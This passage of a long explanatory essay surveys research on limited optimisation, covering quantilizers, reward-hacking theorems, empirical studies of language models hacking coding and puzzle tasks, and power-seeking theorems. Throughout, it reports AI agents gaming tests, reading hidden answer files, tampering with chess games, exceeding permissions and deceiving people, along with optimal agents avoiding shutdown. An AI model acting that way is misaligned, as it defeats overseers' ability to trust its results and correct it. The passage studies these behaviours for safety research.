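A planner's scores can also be wrong because its model of the world is wrong. The planner may then pick a plan that looks good only because of an error in the model, which researchers call model exploitation. One defence is to plan fewer steps ahead, which limits how much the errors can build up.

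*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between the task's discount factor, which sets how much delayed rewards count, and the one the planner uses. A discount factor of γ gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 means 10 steps and 0.99 means 100. If the model is correct, planning with a shorter horizon than the task's saves computation but can only make the policy worse. A shorter horizon can improve the policy, even with unlimited computation, when the planner has estimated its model from limited data.

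They attribute this to overfitting. A planner with γ = 0 takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so mistakes about what happens next cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies are optimal under at least one possible model of the world, until almost every policy is. A planner that chooses among so many policies with little data will often pick one that fits chance patterns in the data.

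They prove a bound on the loss, which is the true value of the best policy minus that of the planner's policy. Suppose the planner has seen each action n times in each state and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R. Write T for the task's effective horizon and H for the planner's. With high probability, the loss is at most

R × (T − H) + 2R × H² × e

where e = √(log(2SAN/p) / 2n), S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could come out best at that horizon, and p is the chance that the bound fails. The term with T − H is the cost of ignoring the distant future. The term with H² is the cost of trusting the model's errors.

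If we hold e fixed as H varies, the bound is lowest at H = 1/(4e). Four times as much data halves e and so doubles the best horizon. With 10 states, two actions, 10,000 observations of each action in each state and p = 5%, the best horizon is about 10 steps for a task whose own horizon is 100. But the bound is almost useless as a guarantee, because it allows a loss of about 95 when the highest possible total is 100.

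Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence from experiments on 1,000 random MDPs, each with 10 states, two actions and a task discount factor of 0.99. The planner estimated a model from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions, then solved it exactly. On average, the best planning discount factor rose with more data but stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of roughly three steps. A designer can choose the horizon by cross-validation, which means planning with one part of the data and testing the plan on the rest. This did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon tested at each data size.

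They found the same pattern in UCT, the tree search from the chess experiments. Here the simulator was correct, but the search could sample only some of the possible futures. UCT earned the most reward at medium search depths, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### How wrong can a model be?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a model is safe to plan with at all. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. A planner that relies on the model would then prefer the worse policy.

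A model might avoid this in two ways. It could rank all policies exactly as reality does, or it could rate some unequal policies as equal but never reverse a pair. The paper proves that the second way is impossible in any set that contains some policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities, unless the model rates every policy in the set the same. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change helps in reality and hurts in the model, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two rankings are identical. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not avoid this result.

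The title sounds more alarming than the theorem is. The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but the two policies may differ by a trivial amount, and a planner may never have to choose between them. The paper itself accepts that small, rare reversals are unlikely to threaten safety. It therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. Let δ be the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any event at the next step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal of this size can occur if the effective horizon is at most

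H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

which the paper calls the safe horizon. With δ = 1% and ε = 1, it is 11 steps. A model 100 times as accurate extends it only to 101 steps. Conversely, a planner with a horizon of 100 and a 1% model error has a guarantee only against reversals larger than about 50, out of a possible total of 100. These are worst-case figures, and many models with the same δ will do better.

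A short horizon also makes a planner neglect distant harm, which neither formula accounts for. A planner that looks 11 steps ahead gives almost no weight to harm that arrives after 100 steps, just as Berliner's chess programs missed losses beyond their search depth.

### Choosing to optimise less

Designers can also limit an agent's selection directly. The simplest way is satisficing, but its results depend heavily on the threshold for "good enough". In the table of five invented plans at the start, plan C had the highest score, 12, and a true value of 0. An agent that picks at random among plans with a score of at least 8 chooses from A, B and C, and gets an average true value of 5.7. If the threshold is 10, only C qualifies, and the agent does as badly as a maximiser.

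Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people take when doing the same job. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

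MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of human traders' actions would cause a crash, and q = 0.01. In the worst case, all the crash-causing actions are in the top hundredth by score. The quantilizer keeps only that hundredth and makes each action in it 100 times as likely, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The chance of a crash is therefore at most one in 10,000. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are dangerous or how the score is wrong.

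The table shows quantilizers choosing from the five plans, with each plan equally likely under the base distribution.

| q | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing C | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Average true value | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0 |

Each further reduction in q raises the average score of the chosen action by less. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen action scores on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for q = 0.1, 2.7 for q = 0.01 and 3.4 for q = 0.001. Each of these tenfold reductions in q multiplies the upper limit on the chance of disaster by ten.

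Best-of-n sampling has a similar protection. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so the probability of choosing it is at most n times its base probability. Picking the best of 100 human-like proposals therefore gives the same cap, a factor of 100, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a quantilizer is the best choice. Suppose the score leaves out some considerations, and the designer knows only that they do little harm on average under the base distribution. Taylor proved that if there is a limit on how much good these considerations can do, a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result. If there is a limit on the harm they can do but not on the good, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee. If there is no limit on either, only imitation has a guarantee.

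Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control problems and games with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, while its true goal was to hop forward without falling. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They achieved more of the true goal than reinforcement learners did in all three tests. They also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but did somewhat worse than it in the other two tests, including the pinball game, the only test where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, which may partly explain the worse results.

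The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. Suppose a crash requires three particular trades in a row, and people make each one 1% of the time, so all three happen once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each trade separately could make all three with certainty if each has the highest score at its step. Ranking whole sequences of trades restores the cap of one in 10,000, but the designer then needs a reliable base distribution over long plans. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend on the choice of base distribution. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

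### The case against taking the maximum over all plans

Some alignment researchers think that designers should not build agents to look for the plan with the highest rating. In one thought experiment, an AI's job is to make diamonds, and a group of people spends 5,000 years studying each possible plan and estimating how many diamonds it will produce. At least one of these plans would probably damage the graders' judgement and lead them to write down an enormous number. An agent that searches all the plans for the highest rating would find it. A simpler goal, such as planting flowers, would not remove the problem, because the weakness is in the graders.

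The argument distinguishes between wanting a result and wanting a high rating for it. Suppose one child wants to work hard at school, and another wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but as they become more intelligent, only the second has a reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement. Ordinary planning is more like the first child's. Someone deciding how to get to the shops compares perhaps three routes, and most of the skill is in thinking of good routes. On this view, an agent that understands the optimizer's curse would steer its thinking away from plans it might overrate.

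Critics reply that an agent that considers only some plans still picks the one it likes best. People consider few plans, yet they fall for scams and join cults, sometimes over ideas they came up with themselves. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would come across many more such ideas. Critics also object that the agent decides what counts as an error in its own judgement, and it may see a clever solution where its designers see an exploit. It is also unclear how to give an AI the first child's motives and not the second's.

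The diamond example is a good reason not to combine exhaustive search with a fixed, fallible grader. It is much weaker evidence against an agent that compares a few dozen plans, because the danger then depends on where those plans come from.

### Limits that fail

Translation systems avoided blank output only because their search happened to miss it. Increasing the beam from 10 to 100 took ten times as long but reduced the share of sentences with a search error only from 57.7% to 53.6%. Search therefore seemed likely to keep missing the blank translations, until a better algorithm found them all.

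A limited search does not always sample the options at random. The exact translation search tries ending the sentence before it tries any word, so if Stahlberg and Byrne had run it without a starting point from beam search and stopped it after one complete translation, it would have returned a blank for every sentence. The cap on best-of-n depends on harmful actions being rare among the proposals, and training the proposing model to get higher scores can make them common. Bad plans may also be easier to find than good ones. Carey mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that scored more by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly than by finishing the race.

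Deliberate limits on search remain in place when hardware gets faster, but they can put an agent at a disadvantage against rivals that have none. A quantilizer based on human chess moves can never play a move that no human would, so it would lose to an ordinary chess program. Opponents of maximising over all plans answer that exhaustive search wastes effort on plans that only fool the agent. That is a good answer if the agent's owner bears the consequences of its mistakes. But the owner of a reckless trading agent may keep the profits for years, while a crash would hurt everyone.

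### Harm and capability

The theorems behind Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe more exactly how harm depends on capability. The paper's harmless baseline is the best policy that someone could choose while knowing nothing about the world or what people want. A robot run by an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there. A fully capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward would instead reshape the world without regard to people's wishes. The paper treats this as far worse than the baseline, and calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

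One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random could hardly get a change accepted, but a very capable one could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

The main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. To keep such an agent's average result at or above the threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

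(1/p) × [V log(V/v) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true reward, with logarithms to base 2. Here v is the average result of maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. To get p, take each possible outcome, work out how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over environments, and use the highest of these probabilities. The factor 1/p appears because many acceptable outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to identify a long list of alternatives.

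With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A person's choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so getting this much information from comparisons alone would take more than two billion of them, though ordinary text also contains information about what people want. The paper gives a far larger expected requirement for its coding agent, of millions or billions of terabytes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

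The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others or, in a second version, nothing about outcomes outside its group. Real preferences have much more structure, which could greatly lower the requirement. The theorem further assumes that designers finalise the reward before the agent starts learning about its environment. The paper suggests updating the reward as people watch the agent work, but its theorems do not cover this.

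The paper models weak agents with a number λ, which measures how strongly the agent favours high-scoring policies over its harmless starting policies. When λ is very small, the change in average true value is roughly λ times the covariance between proxy value and true value among the starting policies. Even a crude proxy therefore improves true value at first, as long as the two are positively correlated among those policies. The theorems do not cover the range between very weak and perfect optimisation, where performance might decline gradually or might improve for a long time and then collapse.

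## Do agents hack their reward when the task is too hard?

In the last two sections, agents chose bad options because they searched widely enough to find them. An agent might also choose a bad option because it cannot carry out the good ones. For example, a coding agent that cannot write a working program may still find a way to make the tests pass. If this is common, we should see more reward hacking on harder tasks, as well as worse results.

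### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving a policy according to the proxy could ever make it worse in truth. Write J₁(π) for the expected total true reward of policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

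J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that the proxy prefers π and the true reward prefers π′. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapted its test for world models from this definition.

A proxy that gives every policy the same value is unhackable but useless. A proxy equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies in the same order, is also unhackable, but it is hard to write down. Designers would like a proxy between these two, which ignores some details but never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies.

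Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. When it scores one set of rooms higher than another, the gap is at least 1. Counting the kitchen can reduce that gap by at most 1, so the proxy never gives the higher score to a set that is worth less to the owner. If the designer leaves out the bedroom too, the proxy scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would get one clean room instead of two.

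Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. Like the result on world models in the last section, it applies to any set that contains an open set of policies, meaning some policy together with all its slight variations. On such a set, every unhackable proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or constant. (The theorem sets aside the case of a constant true reward.) The proof relies on the fact that expected total reward is a weighted sum:

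J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the visit count, the expected number of times π takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function sets a direction in which value rises. If the true reward and the proxy set different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set of policies contains both ends of such a step. As with world models, considering only nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

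Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, such as all policies that never act at random, every true reward has some proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to turn the true reward's direction gradually towards a direction that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the first pair reverses, its two policies tie. A proxy with that direction gives equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

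*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this theorem in 2026 by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, a proxy that is not constant must rank one above the other, so it either agrees completely with the true reward or reverses its ranking. The correction excludes only unusual cases, and the broader conclusion still holds.

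### What the theorems imply for limited agents

The finite theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but it does little to help a designer find one. The proxy in the table at the start was hackable even though there were only five invented plans to choose from.

Many real agents meet the conditions of neither theorem. A neural network with fewer parameters than its environment has states cannot vary its behaviour in every state independently, so the policies it can represent do not contain an open set. The theorem for finite policy sets does not apply either, because the network can represent infinitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set of this kind that allows an unhackable proxy and another on which the same proxy is hackable.

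For any agent, adding policies to the set it can reach may create a pair that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, but it can never remove such a pair. A proxy that is unhackable while an agent can reach only a few policies may therefore become hackable when the agent improves and can reach more.

However, a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition ignores how large a reversal is and whether the agent would come across it. It also counts harmless cases, such as when the proxy gives a low score to an excellent policy that no agent would find. As an example, Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change.

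In a 2022 study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote faulty proxy rewards for several simulated environments and trained agents on them. The agents hacked the reward in 5 of 9 settings. In some training runs of this kind, the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapses.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by its outcome. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. An agent hacks its reward if it optimises the proxy and earns less true reward than the base policy does. Experiments on language models mostly use a looser, everyday meaning, in which a run counts as hacking if the model tries to get credit in a way the task's designers did not intend.

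### A simple cost model

None of these definitions includes the computation needed to find a policy. To add it, suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a task of size n honestly takes 2ⁿ steps, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring takes 50,000 steps whatever the size. Both earn full reward, and everything else earns nothing. The agent prefers the honest solution and hacks only if it doesn't have enough steps to solve the task honestly.

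| Search budget | Solves honestly | Hacks | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps | sizes up to 14 | never | sizes from 15 |
| 1 million steps | sizes up to 19 | sizes from 20 | never |
| 1 billion steps | sizes up to 29 | sizes from 30 | never |

In the model, an agent that can hack does so more on harder tasks, but hacking does not simply rise or fall with capability. At size 25, the weakest agent fails, the middle one hacks and the strongest solves the task. A tester would therefore conclude that capability causes hacking if they compared only the two weaker agents, or that it prevents hacking if they compared only the two stronger ones.

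An agent with no preference for honesty would take whichever route takes less computation. It would hack tasks of size 16 or larger, however large its compute budget. Hacking on tasks that an agent could have solved is therefore evidence against the idea that agents hack only when they have to.

The prediction that agents will hack their reward when a task is too hard assumes that doing the task honestly takes more effort as the task gets harder, that the hack still takes little effort, and that the agent gets no reward for admitting failure. The task does not have to be NP-hard.

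### Testing the effect of difficulty

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this model. The team gave five language models three puzzles: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. Each model could also use a small file system in which the team had hidden the answer and a copy of the game's code with a flaw in it. Software recorded every time a model used either one. The team made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the 15-puzzle by adding shuffles. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, while opening the hidden file should take about the same effort at every level.

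The experiment had five levels of difficulty and ten runs for each combination of model, puzzle and level, or 750 runs in all. For most models and puzzles, the rate of hacking rose with every step up in difficulty. This is good evidence for the prediction, with two reservations. Each rate comes from only ten runs, so a rise from 20% to 30% means one more run with a hack. The software also counted any reading of the hidden file as a hack, even if the model was stuck, looking around for help, and didn't know what the file contained.

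Evidence from programming is harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 tasks, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined them. The paper measures reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets of tests. The largest difference was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the difference rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

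But an agent that honestly tries to build a large program and fails to connect its parts would also show a large difference. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs, while many other failures look like ordinary bad engineering. The proxy also gets worse as the tasks grow. The short tasks average 5,100 lines of code and 53 visible tests, while the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, which is about nine times as much code per test. Longer search did not fix this, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

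A harder task can also be harder to hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a setting that allowed hacking and then tested them on two sets of programming problems. All of them hacked less on the harder set, and the paper suggests that hacks are harder to carry out there. In the cost model, this would mean that hacking also gets harder as n grows, so the first prediction would no longer follow.

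*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of twenty coding tasks. More models tended to attempt hacking on the tasks where scores varied most between runs. The paper treats this variation as a sign that a task is at the limit of what the models can do. Scores vary little both on tasks that models always pass and on tasks they always fail, so this result is weak evidence about hacking on tasks that are far too hard.

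Some well-known figures are weak evidence that harder tasks lead to more cheating. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found cheating in 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks. But cheating can make up a larger share of successes on hard tasks because honest successes are rarer. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 2% of runs regardless of difficulty, and succeeds honestly in 90% of runs on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. Cheating then accounts for 2% of successes on the easy tasks and 17% on the hard ones. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that GPT-5 judged 30% of solutions to hard code-optimisation problems to be hacks, but the paper has no easier set of problems for comparison.

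METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on incidents from public documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. It concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Tasks with no honest solution

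Researchers can push difficulty to its limit by making a task impossible. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini did this with ordinary programming problems in ImpossibleBench, introduced in 2025. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), they changed the problems' tests to contradict the instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail, and any program that passes has exploited the tests. This makes hacks easy to count, though a model could also mistake a contradictory test for a correction to the instructions.

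Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a powerful chess engine, a task that is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, often tampered with the game without being prompted to. Older models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The older models' behaviour fits the cost model well, provided that what matters is whether the agent has information that it cannot succeed honestly.

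The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that a configuration error made one of these tests unsolvable. The model repeatedly tried to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage. One case can't show how often agents do this, but it does show how far a capable agent may go when it cannot complete a task.

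Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for signs of this inside three models. They used everyday stories with no hacking in them to identify a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger as things go badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this activity rose over the turns before a hack. Reducing it moderately made one model, Qwen, cheat less, but reducing it further made Qwen treat failed tests as passed. In another model, GPT-OSS, the activity distinguished hacking runs from honest successes but not from honest failures. In that model, it seems to reflect that the task is going badly, and something else determines whether the model cheats.

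### Do more capable models hack more?

Under the cost model, more capable agents could hack either more or less often, and studies have found both. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, compares several of them. ImpossibleBench found more hacking in more capable models, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The software company Cursor also found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found less hacking in more capable models. Nearly every model passed the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests.

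AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. Roth and colleagues' comparison of twelve models on 21 games shows a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won 58% and 57% of the games in which they did not hack, but Sonnet hacked in 9.5% of runs and GLM in 26%.

The cost model predicts mixed results, so these studies do not contradict it, but they are only weak evidence for it because nearly any pattern would have been compatible with it. A sharper test would follow one family of models on a fixed set of tasks and check whether the outcome on each task goes from failure to hacking to honest success as the models improve. Rogero reports a study by Kunvar Thaman whose results fit part of this sequence. Some models that did not hack the standard version of a task did so on harder variants.

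### What training rewarded

Current differences between models are too large for capability to be a convincing explanation. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
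|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Part of the gap could come from difficulty, since a task that is easy for one model may be out of reach for another. But Gray Swan, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that models often learn to hack in training, when passing a check earns reward whether or not they did the task. AISI also thinks that training methods matter a great deal. Results for OpenAI's models suggest the same. According to Rogero, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Six months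 later, a more capable OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. The tests differ, but a large change in training is probably part of the reason for the contrast.

Experiments support this explanation. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model on examples of hacking that did only minor harm. The model's rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%, although all the tasks were artificial and similar in structure. *It's Just a Small Weapon* first taught some models rules or values to follow, but they still learned to hack when trained on programming tasks with loopholes.

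Training can reinforce a hack only if the model sometimes tries it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to teach models to hack using about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. This is the coverage problem from the section on hardness, in which a learner struggles to find responses that its base model almost never produces.

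Difficulty and training partly overlap as explanations, because training on tasks that are too hard can teach hacking. Suppose a model finds a hack once in 1,000 attempts at any task. It finds an honest solution once in 10 attempts on easy tasks and once in 100,000 on hard ones. Hacks then make up about 1% of the rewarded attempts on easy tasks and 99% on hard ones. A model that trains mostly on the hard tasks will learn to hack, and may then hack on tasks it could solve honestly.

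### Did the models misunderstand the task?

A model might also hack because its instructions are unclear. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o3. On one task, METR added different sentences to the prompt and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack, in 20 runs each:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
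| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences could easily be chance, but clearer instructions did not solve the problem. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR knew of only one case of a human tester cheating in a similar way, although the testers earned more for higher scores and had easier ways to cheat.

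Instructions seem to have more effect on newer models. Roth and colleagues found that all five models they tested hacked less when told to follow the rules, and less again when told explicitly not to hack, though neither instruction stopped it entirely. Raising the stakes had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less when threatened with replacement if they lost. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* also found that the results of its four scenarios depended heavily on wording, so a rate measured with a single prompt is not very informative.

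Models probably do misunderstand what counts as cheating in some cases. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. The people who run the tests can also disagree about what counts as cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* found one suspicious pattern in every model on a certain task, but concluded it was more likely to be ordinary engineering.

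METR's report also found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in over 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the research tasks may be harder, which would fit the cost model. But o3 could also read the whole scoring program on those tasks, which makes a hack easier to find and may give o3 the idea. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

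### Hacking tasks within reach

Roth and colleagues' results suggest that agents sometimes hack tasks they could solve honestly. In games with a hidden answer file, Grok 4.1 Fast hacked in 56% of runs, yet it won 66% of the games it played without hacking. The games it played honestly may have been easier, but it would very likely have won some of the others without hacking.

The same team had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. This could be a habit, but under the cost model it could also be because most of the effort of a hack goes into finding it. If reusing the hack takes almost no effort, hacking becomes easier than solving even easy games, and an agent that first hacked because it was stuck may continue when it no longer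 needs to.

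## Do predictions about perfect maximisers hold for limited agents?

Some of the best-known warnings about advanced AI began as arguments that an agent that always finds the optimum would resist shutdown, take control of its own reward and gather ever more computing power. No real agent is optimal, so it matters how much each argument depends on optimality.

### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves several theorems about optimal policies in MDPs with a finite number of states. As a small example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two positions, where it can stay in either position or move between them but can't leave. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it will go to whichever of these three states has the highest reward and stay there.

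There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three places. The off state gets the 10 in two of them and a position in the room gets it in the other four, so entering the room is optimal in most cases. If the room had 99 positions and all the rewards were different, switching off would be optimal in only 1% of assignments.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

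POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average runs over reward functions R, γ is the discount factor, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the factor in front turns a total into a reward per step. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. Each position in the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

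The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose the futures available after the first action include a relabelled copy of all those available after the second. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. An agent that has switched itself off has only one future, so shutdown tends to be the less favoured action.

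Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but have not proved it. They also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that even agents that are not optimal tend to seek power if someone can redirect them by changing their goals.

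Take a simplified version of Pac-Man with three possible endings. The player dies to a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. Let A be the set that contains only the ghost and B the set that contains the two fruits. A decision rule takes a parameter θ, such as a list of how much each ending is worth, and gives the probability p that the agent ends up in each set. The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement φ of the parameter reverses every preference for A:

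if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ)

If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same arrangement twice, then at least n times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's value with the cherry's or with the apple's.

The table applies several rules to the six ways of assigning values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings.

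| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equal | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Pick the lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Draw two endings at random and take the better | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Pick at random among values of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Pick any ending at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

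All the rules except the last are retargetable. Boltzmann choice, which picks at random but favours higher values, is also retargetable. So are quantilizers if every outcome is equally likely under their base distribution. If the base distribution instead comes from human behaviour, it stays the same when someone rearranges the values, so the result does not apply.

The last column shows that agents following any retargetable rule in the table survive two-thirds of the time on average, because two of the three endings involve survival and these rules treat all endings alike. A perfect maximiser is therefore no more likely to survive, on average, than an agent that picks an ending at random.

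The agent does need to be able to bring about the outcome it picks. The random agent in the table picks an outcome at random and then competently achieves it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats random behaviour as harmless, but this doesn't contradict the table, because the paper is describing a robot that moves at random and falls over. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a random destination and turning a steering wheel at random.

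Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. No change to the rewards can make it leave, so it is not retargetable. A better algorithm might be able to explore the next three rooms. If it stayed in the first room because a key earned more than a sword, swapping those two rewards would make it leave to fetch a sword. They speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

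In this account, limited agents are safe only while they can't carry out the relevant plans. The same theorem applies to an agent that can carry them out, even if it is far from optimal.

### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

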